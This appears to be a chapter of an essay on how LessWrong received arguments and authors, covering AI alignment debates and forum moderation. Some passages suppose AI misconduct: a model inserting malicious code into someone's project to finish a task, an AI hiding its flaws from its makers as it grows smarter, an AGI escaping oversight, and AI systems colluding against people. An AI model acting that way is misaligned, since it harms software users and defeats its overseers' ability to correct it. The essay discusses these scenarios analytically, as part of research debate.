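Michael Cohen joined the exchange with a different complaint. He had designed an agent that, he said, would provably regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. The agent is deliberately pessimistic. It considers many possible models of the world, assumes the worst plausible one is true, and can hand a decision to a human mentor when its own options look bad. Cohen said that LessWrong users looked for reasons to give up on the idea. They told him that nobody could compute what the agent should do, that it needed too much data, and that the proof assumed the true model of the world was among those the agent considered. These are serious limitations, but nobody seemed curious whether further research could overcome them.

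Cohen was careful to say that nobody had treated him rudely. He suspected that readers lost interest partly because a positive result would have required them to be less pessimistic about AI. He also thought they should have been more surprised, since many believed such a theorem was impossible.

Habryka's simpler explanation was that the paper was very dense, as Cohen had warned when he posted it on LessWrong, and that equally dense papers with gloomier conclusions don't get much discussion either. He offered to try writing a more approachable version. His explanation fits the reception of Adam Bales's academic paper on coherence, which drew far less interest than Thornley's more readable essay on the same question. But Habryka gave no figures for gloomy papers, so his comparison remains an impression. Cohen's case also provides little evidence of deference, because he didn't mention a prominent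 critic whose verdict the others could have followed.

### Authors who never post

Habryka found it strange that someone would criticise LessWrong for how people had treated him elsewhere. He runs the website and can't control what its readers say at conferences. He thought that if Hadfield-Menell had posted his view of CIRL while Shah, Chan and Filan were around to discuss it, readers would have engaged in depth and quickly changed their minds. Chan guessed that someone could have improved the conversation a lot by spending about 25 hours using the framework to analyse alignment proposals that LessWrong readers already cared about.

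They may be right. Thornley was an academic too, and he did well on the forum by telling its best-known writers they were wrong. But Hadfield-Menell had already spent many hours explaining his work to people from the community, and he expected more of the same in writing. As an example of the reception he feared, he cited the comment Yudkowsky made to Kulveit's group. That comment dates from 2022, after Hadfield-Menell had finished his doctorate, so it can't have caused his decision to stay away as a student. His in-person conversations are a more likely cause.

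An author can be deterred in this way without leaving any trace on the site. Habryka's search found no hostile thread or downvoted post, but that is also consistent with Hadfield-Menell having had no interest in posting. Herbie Bradley, another participant, said he had read LessWrong for over a decade without ever engaging there, because he disagreed with its standards and its basic assumptions about AI. He was not a strong supporter of academia either, since he had stopped taking peer review seriously. To find out how many others like him there are, someone would have to ask researchers who have never posted.

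Hadfield-Menell now trains researchers, and he said that experiences like these influence how often he cites LessWrong and whether he recommends it to his students.

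## An argument dismissed in 2013 and argued again in 2023: will AI know what we mean?

Hadfield-Menell complained that LessWrong readers spent years refuting a claim he had never made. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI make the same complaint about some of their critics, in their case over the claim that a powerful AI would do harm because it misunderstood its instructions. Richard Loosemore, who taught mathematics and physics at Wells College, thought this idea made no sense, and his article about it led to a very long argument on LessWrong in September 2013. Yudkowsky warned readers that Loosemore was a "known permanent idiot". Ten years later, after OpenAI's GPT-4 had shown that software could follow ordinary instructions sensibly, Matthew Barnett raised a related question on the site, and MIRI's best-known writers argued with him about it.

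### A machine too clever to be so confused

Many warnings about AI describe a wish that goes wrong. In Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a device called the Outcome Pump brings about whatever future its owner describes. The owner wants to save their mother from a burning building and asks for her to be farther from its centre, so the device hurls her out. The device also has a Regret Button and avoids any future in which the owner presses it, so when the owner reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them. In a common AI version of the story, engineers tell a superintelligent machine to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure, while they beg it to stop.

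Loosemore thought the dopamine story contradicted itself. He argued that a machine that couldn't tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also misunderstand most other things, such as how to aim a weapon, and so would never become powerful enough to threaten anyone.

Loosemore said in the LessWrong thread that readers had confused his argument with a cruder one, that a machine too dumb to understand "be friendly" is too dumb to be dangerous. His point was about consistency, since the story requires a machine that ignores everything people have written about happiness yet makes no comparable mistake when outwitting the people trying to unplug it. He said that anyone who believed in such a machine had to show that it was possible.

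Loosemore developed the argument in a 2014 symposium paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, where he called the whole class of doomsday scenarios logically incoherent. In the version he posted on LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he predicted that the kind of machine these scenarios describe would notice the incoherence in its own design and change itself, probably becoming safer.

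### Understanding a wish and wanting to grant it

Rob Bensinger, later one of MIRI's main public voices, wrote the best-known answer, *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013). He agreed that a superintelligence would understand our wishes, probably better than we do. But he pointed out that a genie who ruins a wish might just not care what the wisher meant, though people assume it must be stupid, weak or cruel.

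Suppose programmers define pleasure as the level of dopamine in people's brains and build a machine that ranks every plan by how much dopamine it would produce. The machine learns from novels that people don't want to spend their lives on a dopamine drip, and it predicts that its makers will call such a plan a terrible mistake. But this knowledge affects its ranking only by letting it predict that people will try to interfere. The machine has no reason to do what its makers intended unless they built it to care about their intentions. MIRI later compared this to people, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

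Bensinger objected to the idea that programmers could simply tell the machine to do what they mean. He argued that they would have to write this instruction into the "seed", the simpler program that later improves itself into a superintelligence, and the seed might not be clever enough to understand it. They also couldn't ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, since they need the code before the superintelligence exists. A machine that grew from a faulty seed could work out what its makers should have written, but it wouldn't want to adopt it. He also thought goodness was harder to train than intelligence, because programmers can easily reward a machine for getting smarter but not for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas.

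Bensinger's distinction answers the charge of incoherence, because the machine he describes understands happiness as well as it understands anything else, but chooses its actions by a standard that its makers got wrong. His argument about the seed is weaker, because he assumes that machines will learn what people mean only when the machines are already too powerful to correct.

Phil Goetz, who had long experience building AI systems, came closest to questioning that assumption. He noticed that people on LessWrong always imagined programmers writing an AI's goals as a formal specification, and he asked whether it would be safer to give the instructions in English. A single mistake could make a formal specification fail completely, but he thought an AI that misread English instructions would more likely smother people with care than turn them into paperclips.

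Bensinger replied that the machine would still translate the English into some formal representation, so the extra step only added another place for things to go wrong. Another reader worried that an AI trying to satisfy its own reading of a sentence would pick the easiest reading to satisfy. Someone answered that the AI would judge switching to an easier reading by its current one, and so would gain nothing from it. Today's chatbots take instructions in English, which makes Goetz's question look very good in hindsight. He had attributed the idea to Loosemore, but Loosemore replied that he wasn't proposing it.

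### "Known permanent idiot"

Yudkowsky and Loosemore had fallen out by 2006, when Yudkowsky banned Loosemore from SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Loosemore said Yudkowsky also told the other members not to discuss him. Goetz, who had read many of the emails, recalled that Loosemore disagreed often and without much tact, and that Yudkowsky dismissed him as a stupid troll instead of addressing his arguments. Another reader faulted Loosemore for demanding an outside adjudicator for a scientific argument and Yudkowsky for ending a dispute by banning his opponent.

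Loosemore brought up the ban in a 2012 thread about the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He described the institute as cult-like and predicted that readers would downvote his comment until it was hidden. One reader had upvoted the comment for its technical criticism, but switched to a downvote because Loosemore made serious accusations without linking to any evidence. Another advised him to post his criticism under a new name without revealing who he was. That would have been a good test of whether people were voting on the argument or on who made it, but there is no sign that he tried it.

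Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, had also clashed with Loosemore on Facebook. Loosemore had complained there that LessWrong sent his comments to the trash within a day of Yudkowsky taking an interest in a thread. Muehlhauser explained that readers had downvoted the comments, and that the site collapses low-scoring comments but lets anyone open them with a click. The correction was fair, but Muehlhauser also passed another judgement on Loosemore's character, calling the complaint "misleading to the point of being dishonest" and comparing it to the messages behind the 2006 ban.

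In the 2013 thread, Yudkowsky advised readers to "ponder carefully before deciding to spend much time arguing with" Loosemore, unless they were collecting clear examples of the fallacy. This advice was about Loosemore himself and didn't explain what was wrong with his argument. Goetz objected that Loosemore was a professor with about twenty publications on AI. Others found that fewer of the papers were about AI than Goetz had said, and Yudkowsky replied that a professor at some tiny college could still be a permanent idiot.

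Readers voted down many of Loosemore's comments so quickly that he complained they were vanishing. At the time, the site collapsed any comment whose score fell to −4. Bensinger noted that readers had done the same to some of Yudkowsky's comments. A reader who thought Loosemore was wrong about most of the AI questions told Yudkowsky that the discussion should take place anyway, and that a grudge from an old mailing list was derailing it. Bensinger's essay has 121 points and nearly 500 comments, so the warning didn't stop people from arguing.

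Loosemore's conduct gave readers their own reasons to downvote him. He asked whether Yudkowsky would like to discuss the insult "with me, or with my attorney". Bensinger advised him to stick to the substance, because people found his complaints histrionic. Another reader, who went through Loosemore and Bensinger's long exchange on Bensinger's blog, wrote that Loosemore kept saying that Bensinger had missed his point, without making any particular effort to address Bensinger's. That reader also thought Yudkowsky's insult was wrong.

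A user called shminux had looked up Loosemore's publications and decided to ignore whatever he wrote. Shminux said they were no expert on AI, weren't convinced by Yudkowsky either, and could judge only by outward signs of expertise, so they were deferring to those signs rather than to Yudkowsky. Another user pointed out that Loosemore had written papers with Ben Goertzel, whom shminux had just placed at the top of the field. People then argued about whether Goertzel's approval was worth anything and whether Yudkowsky was a crank, which didn't help anyone decide whether an AI would care what people meant.

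Loosemore got better replies when he posted his paper on LessWrong. One response, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, corrected his account of Yudkowsky's position without judging Loosemore personally. Loosemore had suggested that the machine in the story must regard its own conclusions as infallible. The response explained that Yudkowsky's machine would listen to people's protests, understand them and revise its beliefs, but that none of this would change its goals. Loosemore said that most of the comments were constructive and had given him material for at least two more papers, though his karma still fell by a net 13 points in a couple of days.

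### GPT-4 and the other half of the problem

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI more optimistic. He divided the old problem into producing an explicit function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and making an AI care about maximising that score. He thought MIRI had considered both tasks hard, and that GPT-4 had made the first look much easier. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, and he later added a warning at the top of the post against reading it that way.

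Barnett argued that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when people ask it which outcomes are good, and that it usually does what they meant. Developers could therefore ask a later model about any outcome and use its answers as the scoring function. Understanding human values isn't enough for this, because a model that understands them might still lie or stay silent. The scores would give developers a goal to set for another AI, but they would still have to make that AI care about it.

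He supported his history with quotations from MIRI. In 2016 Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the *Fantasia* scene in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this pretty realistic for fictional AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. In 2010 Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to someone who had written that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

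Later developments have undercut that last exchange. GPT-4 could understand a great many English sentences but was nowhere near controlling the Earth's destiny. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early, and that this had changed some of their models of AI.

### What MIRI said it had always meant

MIRI's writers did not concede the main point. Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's picture of the world, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Soares didn't recall people arguing that AI would fail to grasp human values. As he remembered it, they had expected AI to read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what it needed to know, and had thought the hard part was making it care. He had long held that most of the problem was aiming a powerful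 mind at any target at all.

Barnett answered that he had already granted this. He also read Bensinger's 2013 essay differently. In his reading, the genie cares intensely about the goal its programmers wrote down and ignores only what they meant by it. He therefore took the essay to be largely about programmers specifying goals badly, and GPT-4 had made goals easier to specify. The text supports him, since Bensinger traces the disaster to programmers who don't fully understand human values when they write the code.

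A commenter who tried to explain MIRI's view made a stronger objection. An AI's answers to moral questions are not the same as human values, and a system that searches hard enough for outcomes that get approving answers will find some that shouldn't have been approved. Suppose a model judges plans as well as a sensible person, except that one plan in 100,000 is a disaster that it rates above every good plan. Someone who asks about 100 plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a plan. An AI that searches a million plans for the highest score has a 99.995% chance of encountering at least one, and will then choose it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model can reliably answer a person's questions and still be dangerous when an AI searches for the plans it rates highest.

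Barnett thought that MIRI had to choose between two positions. One was that it had wanted a function far better than human judgement, but Yudkowsky had said he would settle for an AI that didn't kill everyone. The other was that it had been worried about something language models now nearly provided, since MIRI had complained on one of its pages that as of 2017 nobody had a workable proposal. The example suggests a third possibility, that human-level judgement is good enough for a person but not for a machine that can find the rare cases where that judgement is wrong. Barnett was still right that MIRI had described the function as an unsolved problem in its own right, and that GPT-4 was progress on it.

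Yudkowsky later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* denying that the story was about AI. The story's Outcome Pump indeed has no mind, but Bensinger had presented his 2013 essay as a follow-up, so readers who took the story as a parable about AI had good reason to.

### Why Barnett got a better hearing

Nobody warned readers off Barnett. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and others argued with what they thought he had said. People were still assessing the post more than a year later, in LessWrong's review of its 2023 posts. Seth Herd called it extremely important but "not well executed", and blamed its confrontational tone for the lack of progress in the discussion. Barnett agreed that he had been careless with his wording and restated his main idea more clearly. Loosemore had called similar advice a patronising rebuke in 2013.

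As with Loosemore, though, people answered the most familiar version of the argument. Another reviewer thought many of the early replies to Barnett were defensive and attacked him for claims he hadn't made.

Yudkowsky's insult can't fully explain why the two arguments were received differently. Barnett had no old feud with him, made a narrower claim and quoted the texts he was criticising, as Thornley had done a few months earlier. Quintin Pope's critique had also shown that many readers wanted Yudkowsky to answer this kind of challenge. Above all, Barnett could point to GPT-4. In 2013 nobody could test how well a general AI would follow instructions, so readers had little to judge by except the argument and their opinion of the person making it.

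### Answers and actions

A model's answers show what it understands, but testers can learn what it is motivated to do only by watching how it behaves. Suppose they ask a model whether slipping malicious code into a stranger's software project would be harmful, and it answers yes. They then give it a task it can finish only by doing this, and it inserts the code.

Such a result would be hard to reconcile with Loosemore's confidence that a capable machine would notice the conflict and correct itself. It would fit Bensinger's distinction well, even if nobody had given the model a formal goal to follow to the letter. The model might have learned in training to put finishing a task ahead of other things it knew mattered.

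Part of Barnett's idea would still hold even then. If a model can recognise the harm and describe it in plain English, developers could have a separate copy review each action before it goes ahead.

Barnett relied on language models' behaviour as well as their answers. Looking back on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* a year later, he wrote that the models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, rather than taking the words to a disastrous extreme. The commenter who had explained MIRI's view was less reassured, because even models less capable than people had sometimes scored well on a measure without doing what it was meant to encourage.

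A later commenter under *The genie knows, but doesn't care* pointed to constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. The commenter saw it as proof that developers can use an AI's understanding of ethics to change what it is motivated to do, and thought the idea had been just as reasonable in 2013. If such training works reliably, it weakens Bensinger's claim that programmers can't easily reward a machine for good answers to ethical dilemmas. But a model that behaves well in training may still act differently in situations its training didn't cover.

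### What the insult added

Bensinger was right that understanding people's wishes doesn't make a machine want to fulfil them, but he and Yudkowsky were wrong about when machines would gain that understanding. Language models learned what people mean while still weak enough for developers to study and retrain, an opportunity the 2013 essay did not foresee. That opportunity may not last. One commenter in the original thread warned that a flawed design can work well as long as the AI can't outwit its makers, but can give it a motive to hide its flaws from them as it gets smarter.

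Bensinger's essay contained everything that was right in the dismissal, so readers didn't need Yudkowsky's verdict on Loosemore to learn it. The verdict moved much of the discussion to Loosemore's publications, college and past, while Goetz's question about instructions in English got only a few replies. A calmer thread might not have got much further, since nobody had a language model to experiment with. But people could have asked when machines would learn what we mean, and how their makers could use that understanding, without accepting Loosemore's conclusion.

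People also used Bensinger's title to end conversations. Another commenter on the essay argued in numbered steps that a sufficiently capable AI would very likely not be confused about what it was meant to do. Someone replied by quoting the title and adding, "It's like you haven't read the OP at all."

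## Authors who stopped posting: a newcomer's farewell and the ban of a long-standing critic

In 2025 a LessWrong newcomer posting as funnyfranco announced that he was leaving because readers kept downvoting his essays and calling his argument old without showing where it had appeared before or what was wrong with it. The same year, Habryka banned Said Achmiz, one of the site's most persistent critics, for three years. Habryka believed that Achmiz's questions had been driving other authors away for most of a decade. Fame played little part in either case. No celebrated researcher led the reaction against funnyfranco, and Achmiz owed much of his influence to how often and how persistently he commented.

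### An argument readers thought they knew

The newcomer signed his essays "A. Nobody". In *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, he argued that people will lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that reasons as well as a human in every domain. He wrote that even an AGI that starts out aligned will eventually change its goals, and that its first move will be to escape oversight.

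His reason was that safety measures reduce performance, so a company or country that insists on them will lose to a competitor that doesn't. He concluded that alignment under competitive pressure is impossible, not just difficult, and that capitalism only speeds up an outcome that would happen under other systems too. On the Effective Altruism Forum, funnyfranco also wrote that cooperation by 99.9% of the world would only delay this outcome, because the other 0.1% could still build the machine that destroys everyone.

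The response was muted. A. Nobody then wrote a second essay, claiming that people reject the argument even when they can't refute it because they are reluctant to change their view of the world. After more downvotes he published *On Downvotes, Cultural Fit, and Why I Won't Be Posting Again*, in which he imagined an amateur astronomer who spots an asteroid heading for Earth and can't get the professionals to look. By then his karma was so low that he couldn't post again until the following Monday.

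The farewell finally prompted discussion of the essays. Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong regular who admitted he had only skimmed the main essay, thought almost every reader either already accepted its basic case or disagreed on a subtler point it didn't cover. He rewrote the analogy so that the amateur walks into a conference about diverting the asteroid and uses blurry photographs to argue that the asteroid exists.

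Other readers objected to the essay's length and its focus on capitalism, which looked political on a site that is wary of politics. Several disliked the use of AI. The author had edited the essay with ChatGPT and appended a conversation with it. One sympathetic reader hadn't read the essay because he expected to agree with it, and advised the author to give people a reason to start reading.

Funnyfranco said that people had often told him his argument was old, but that nobody could say where it had appeared. One reply then linked to several earlier texts, including a 2011 write-up that warned that an arms race might leave no room for caution. He called this the best reply he had ever had, but said that none of the texts went as far as he did. Someone else linked to *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander's 2014 essay on how competition pushes everyone towards results nobody wants. Funnyfranco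 called this the kind of vague dismissal he had been complaining about. He had a point, because a link alone doesn't show where an argument fails, but he had been asking for links.

He was also right that the older texts don't go as far as calling alignment impossible. His claim that it is impossible needed the most support, and another reader told him he had shown only that competition could end in extinction. He answered that, given enough time, "could" becomes "will".

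Like Landry, he treats a risk that people might reduce as fixed. Suppose 50 organisations can build a dangerous AI and each has a 1% chance per year of breaking a safety agreement. The chance that all of them keep it for ten years is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If governments reduce the number of capable organisations to five, the chance rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Partial cooperation still fails eventually if nothing else changes, but people could use those years to make AI safer or strengthen the agreement.

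### A pile-on without a leader

Nobody in the farewell thread cited a verdict by Yudkowsky, Christiano or anyone of similar standing. Ruthenis was probably the best-known participant. His sceptical forecast of AI progress from March 2025 has 377 points, more than almost anything else from that month. But he can't have set off the downvotes that led to the farewell, because he wrote as someone looking at the main essay for the first time.

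Funnyfranco did quote someone he called "a very prominent member of AI safety", who had replied with an opinion based on a brief description, without reading the paper. He didn't name this person, and he mentioned the reply alongside emails that others had ignored. There is no sign that voters knew about the reply.

A pile-on therefore doesn't need a prominent commenter to lead it. Readers who have seen many essays about AI races can each downvote another within a minute, and the combined score looks like a considered judgement even if few of them finished reading. Some may also have voted to match the existing score. Funnyfranco apologised to one reader for the downvotes on that reader's sympathetic comment, which suggests that people were voting partly on which side a comment took.

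His reception on the Effective Altruism Forum makes it less likely that an unlucky first vote explains everything. He earned 22 karma there, and commenters raised similar objections to the argument. The two sites share many readers, so this wasn't an independent test, but a chance run of early downvotes on LessWrong would not have affected his score on the other forum.

Funnyfranco's own conduct made things worse. He told people who disagreed that they were proving his point, and took the lack of a refutation as evidence that his argument was too strong to refute. After the farewell he posted ChatGPT's assessment of the debate and challenged readers to put the argument to a language model themselves. Ruthenis pointed out an error in the assessment. He had jokingly called his own comment a thoughtless kneejerk reaction, and ChatGPT had misinterpreted this as an insult to funnyfranco. Another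 reader said there were few detailed replies because refuting a bad argument takes much longer than writing one.

Established authors get ignored as well. A commenter tried to console funnyfranco with the example of Eric Drexler, whose work on AI services influenced Kulveit's group. Drexler had complained that nobody had made an explicit argument that AI systems would collude against people, seven years after he questioned whether they would.

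### When a low score also limits posting

On LessWrong, a low score can restrict an author's later posts and comments as well as how many people see the current post. In 2023, when interest in AI brought a surge of new accounts, the moderators considered limiting new users to one comment a day and one post a week until readers upvoted them. They compared a first post to an admissions essay and asked newcomers to state their main point in about three sentences.

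The moderators had a serious reason for the limit. The original LessWrong had declined in the 2010s, and they thought this was largely because experienced users left, at a faster rate as quality fell. A limit that protects those users' time may keep more good authors than it drives away.

A posting limit based on karma makes it harder to recover from early downvotes, because an author has to publish something to earn the upvotes that would lift the limit. If ten people criticise a newcomer who may comment once a day, replying to each of them takes ten days, by which time most readers have moved on. Because strong votes count for more, a few established users can hide a post and slow down its author. Funnyfranco could still answer critics under his farewell, so the delay mainly affected his new posts.

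Another newcomer, who had been posting for about four months, described the same problem in *Why am I getting downvoted on Lesswrong*. They wrote that downvotes had left them unable to take part and that nobody had explained what was wrong. A reader who checked the newcomer's record replied that they could find only one downvoted post and a lot of comments with hardly any votes, and called this normal.

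soycarts (2025), in *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting*, complained of spending hours on a post and getting nothing but a couple of downvotes. Readers gave that complaint, published on 12 September, a score of −4, but it also drew 26 comments. Like funnyfranco, soycarts got more discussion by protesting about the silence than by writing about the original subject.

### Seven years of arguing with one critic

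Achmiz had been on LessWrong longer than its current moderators and had built two websites that helped keep its early writing available. Habryka guessed that a survey would rank Achmiz about twentieth among the people who had most shaped the site's culture, and he thought that ranking was too low. Habryka announced the ban in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, where he estimated that he had spent about a hundred hours a year, for almost all of the past seven years, trying to change how Achmiz commented.

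According to Habryka, the trouble usually began with a short question or remark from Achmiz implying that the author had been careless or broken some norm. The author wrote a long answer, which Achmiz dismissed as inadequate or as proof of his point. The author tried again, with the same result. If someone asked what standard he was applying, Achmiz said he was only discussing the subject and wasn't judging anybody. The author eventually gave up, believing that much of LessWrong disliked them, and probably never posted again.

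Criticizing a post is easier than defending it. Habryka guessed that a satisfactory answer to a critical comment takes about five times as long to write as the comment itself. At that rate, if a critic spends 40 minutes writing four comments, the author needs 200 minutes to answer them. An author who stops replying also seems to have lost the argument, while the critic can leave the discussion without explanation.

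Achmiz thought that last consequence was right. He had written that when an author doesn't answer a request for a definition or an example, "the author should be interpreted as ignorant." The moderators had replied that LessWrong imposes no duty to answer. Habryka thought this correction was useless because most people would never see it, and each new question implied the duty again.

Habryka also suspected that the votes misled authors. Many people vote on a first comment, but he thought that three replies down, almost nobody voted except the moderators and a few very active users with strong votes. An author could easily mistake this small group's preferences for the opinion of the whole forum. This was only a suspicion, since votes are anonymous even to administrators and he had not looked at the data.

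The moderators tried milder measures before banning Achmiz. They warned him in 2017 and 2018. They also encouraged authors to use the tools announced in *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, which let authors ban individual users from their own posts. Achmiz argued that authors who did this deserved public criticism. In 2023 the moderators limited him to three comments per post per week for three months, and his behaviour improved for a while. Shortly before the final ban, another author barred him, and he and others called that author a coward. Four of the arguments about his conduct ran to between 32,000 and 64,000 words each, about 192,000 in total.

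The ban also took away his votes. Habryka gave him ten days to send a response to include in the announcement and two weeks to defend himself in a thread below it. He asked anyone leaving over the ban to do it "loudly", so that he would know.

### How good was the evidence?

Habryka had asked many people what they thought of LessWrong's culture. More than half either praised it for forcing people to get their arguments together or said posting there was unrewarding because commenters tore apart some minor point. When he asked how they had formed this impression, he often found that a comment by Achmiz had played a large part. Achmiz was also among the users people complained about most.

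Such conversations are useful, but they don't show how many authors would have stayed without Achmiz. Shortly before the ban, sunwillrise, who agreed with most of Achmiz's criticisms, wondered whether Achmiz had helped to push away some of the site's best writers. In *sunwillrise's Shortform* (2024), gwern answered that Achmiz rarely replied to him and that those replies weren't why he wrote less there. He thought Achmiz was probably responsible only indirectly, by helping to make gwern's own website a more attractive place to write. He also said it would be strange if people wrote as much on LessWrong in 2025 as they had in 2015. Ben Pace, a moderator, added that most people don't keep up a blog for ten years.

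These replies concern famous writers who can publish elsewhere. Newcomers are more likely to be put off, and one former reader's account supports Habryka on this point. They wrote under *Banning Said Achmiz and broader thoughts on moderation* that they had been afraid of Achmiz, and attributed about an eighth of their decision to drift away to him and most of the rest to the effort of learning the site's concepts. The moderators could test the effect more directly by checking whether first-time authors who got a comment from Achmiz were less likely to post again than similar authors who didn't.

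The examples in the announcement are also open to dispute. In May 2026 a friend of Achmiz's who had written more than 100 LessWrong posts published a long rebuttal, *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, which has 70 points. It examines a 2018 exchange in which Benjamin Hoffman explained yeast and claimed that readers could now make hard cider from apples. Achmiz pointed to instructions saying that simple methods produce poor cider. Habryka cited this as part of the pattern of insinuation but, as the friend objected, never considered whether Achmiz was right. A correct objection can still be rude or trivial, but a moderator needs to know whether it is correct before calling it a waste of the author's time.

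Habryka describes threads derailed by "some extremely confident assumption about what you intended to say", which weakens the friend's rebuttal. The friend infers that commenters didn't commonly misrepresent posts because the unhappy authors Habryka paraphrases a few lines earlier never accuse them of it. The friend also asked why Habryka needed a sitewide ban when authors could already exclude Achmiz themselves. Habryka answered that Achmiz had campaigned against authors who did so, which would make a nervous newcomer reluctant to try.

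Habryka wanted a severe penalty partly because veiled aggression is hard to prove. If someone gains 10 from misconduct and moderators catch it one time in five, the penalty has to exceed 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 to deter them. A commenter objected that when misconduct is hard to detect, moderators can also easily mistake innocent behavior for it, and Habryka agreed that his formula ignored this. Heavier penalties do more harm when moderators punish someone who was asking a sincere question.

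### Who will criticise now?

Wei Dai expected the ban to reduce criticism on LessWrong rather than improve it. He explained in the comments on the ban that critics have little to gain. If a critic finds a fatal flaw in an ordinary post, readers soon forget both the post and the comment. If the critic is wrong, the post stays popular and the embarrassing comment stays underneath it. Asking a quick question is safer, but even that can take time and lose goodwill, so Dai rarely asked one. He thought other readers could learn from even a lazy objection that someone had looked at the post and what they had found.

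Habryka replied that unpleasant threads also discourage critics, including him. He pointed out that a good objection can now appear in Popular Comments, and that critics can turn a comment into a post. His example was *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, then the second most upvoted post in the site's history. But Christiano wrote it, so its success is weak evidence of what an unknown critic can expect. Another commenter was more persuasive, listing critical comments that had earned 70 or more points and, in one case, a bounty offer of about $700. This commenter didn't expect the ban to change how they wrote.

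Others were less confident. One called Achmiz's comments clear and valuable, and often the only good objection to a vague post. Another said Achmiz had spoken for quieter readers, who would now worry that objecting too hard might get them banned as well. A third user, apparently sunwillrise, whose old posts now appear as anonymous, deactivated their account in protest. Several supporters of the ban begged this user to stay, because they thought the user offered the same kind of useful criticism without the sneering.

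Their reaction suggests that people can object bluntly without showing contempt. It doesn't show how much a forum loses when it removes someone who does both. Achmiz's friend described emailing him draft after draft of a confusing passage and eventually cutting a favourite analogy that a politer reader might have let stand. That kind of persistent criticism works well when the author has asked for it.

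### What downvotes and reverts do to people

Research on other sites gives some idea of how authors respond to rejection. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Justin Cheng, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jure Leskovec (2014) studied about 40 million comments on four news sites. They paired comments of similar predicted quality, written by people with similar histories, where readers had favoured one and downvoted the other, and compared what the two authors did next. The downvoted authors wrote more, their comments got worse, and they downvoted other people more. Praise didn't make authors write more or better. Authors who had received no votes at all were the most likely to leave.

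Funnyfranco's behaviour fits this pattern, since he responded to downvotes with a second essay, a farewell and then another post. The study also gives moderators a reason to limit downvoted users, who might otherwise fill the site with worse material. But an author who has spent weeks on an essay may react differently from someone who can write a comment on a news story in a minute. The matching also can't rule out that readers noticed a fault that the researchers' measure of quality missed.

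Wikipedia is a closer comparison, because contributors do substantial work and experienced members can undo ("revert") it with a click. *Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) analysed 400,000 revisions to see what happened to editors after a revert. Reverts strongly discouraged editors from contributing, but Wikipedia still gained more good work from reverts than it lost, because the editors who stayed improved. The damage was worst when a much more experienced editor reverted a newcomer. This is a reason to worry more about a veteran dismissing a newcomer's first post than about the same comment on an established author's post.

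People tend to break rules when they are behaving unusually badly, so they would often improve afterwards even without a rebuke. Later research has tried to separate this improvement from the effect of the rebuke. Kumar Bhargav Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Moderators there sometimes take a while to delete a comment, so the researchers could compare what users wrote before and after the deletion. Deletion made people break fewer rules immediately afterwards, but the researchers found no evidence of other improvements.

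Giving reasons seems to help. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who were told why a post was removed were less likely to have later posts removed. Moderators chose when to explain, so they may have picked the people most willing to learn. Still, a sentence of explanation takes little time to write, and it would have answered the most common complaint among LessWrong's downvoted newcomers.

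### Lost authors and missed errors

Whether a harsh critic is worth keeping depends on how many authors leave, how many errors only the critic would catch, and how much those errors matter. Suppose that without the critic a forum gets 100 posts a year, 80 sound and 20 with a serious error, and readers catch 8 of the errors. With the critic, it gets 10% fewer posts, 72 sound and 18 flawed, but readers catch 12 of the errors.

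| | Sound posts | Errors nobody challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Without the critic | 80 | 12 |
| With the critic, 10% fewer posts | 72 | 6 |

With the critic present, the forum has eight fewer sound posts and six fewer unchallenged errors. The forum is better off if an unchallenged error does more than 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.3, times as much harm as a sound post does good. If 20% of posts disappear instead, and the critic is equally good at catching errors, the figure rises to 2.4. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about Achmiz's manners could still disagree about the ban. People who fear that a mistaken idea about AI safety could shape years of research will tolerate much more rudeness to catch it than people who expect the next important idea to come from a nervous newcomer.

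Nobody knows the real numbers, and the number of authors who left is especially hard to find. Habryka could read every complaint about Achmiz, and Habryka's critics could collect Achmiz's best comments. But an author who posts once, reads the replies and never returns leaves almost nothing to count, and researchers like Hadfield-Menell, who decided not to post at all, leave even less. The former reader who had been afraid of Achmiz said so publicly only because another supporter of the ban encouraged them to. That supporter also offered $5 to anyone who disagreed with the ban and would say so on LessWrong.
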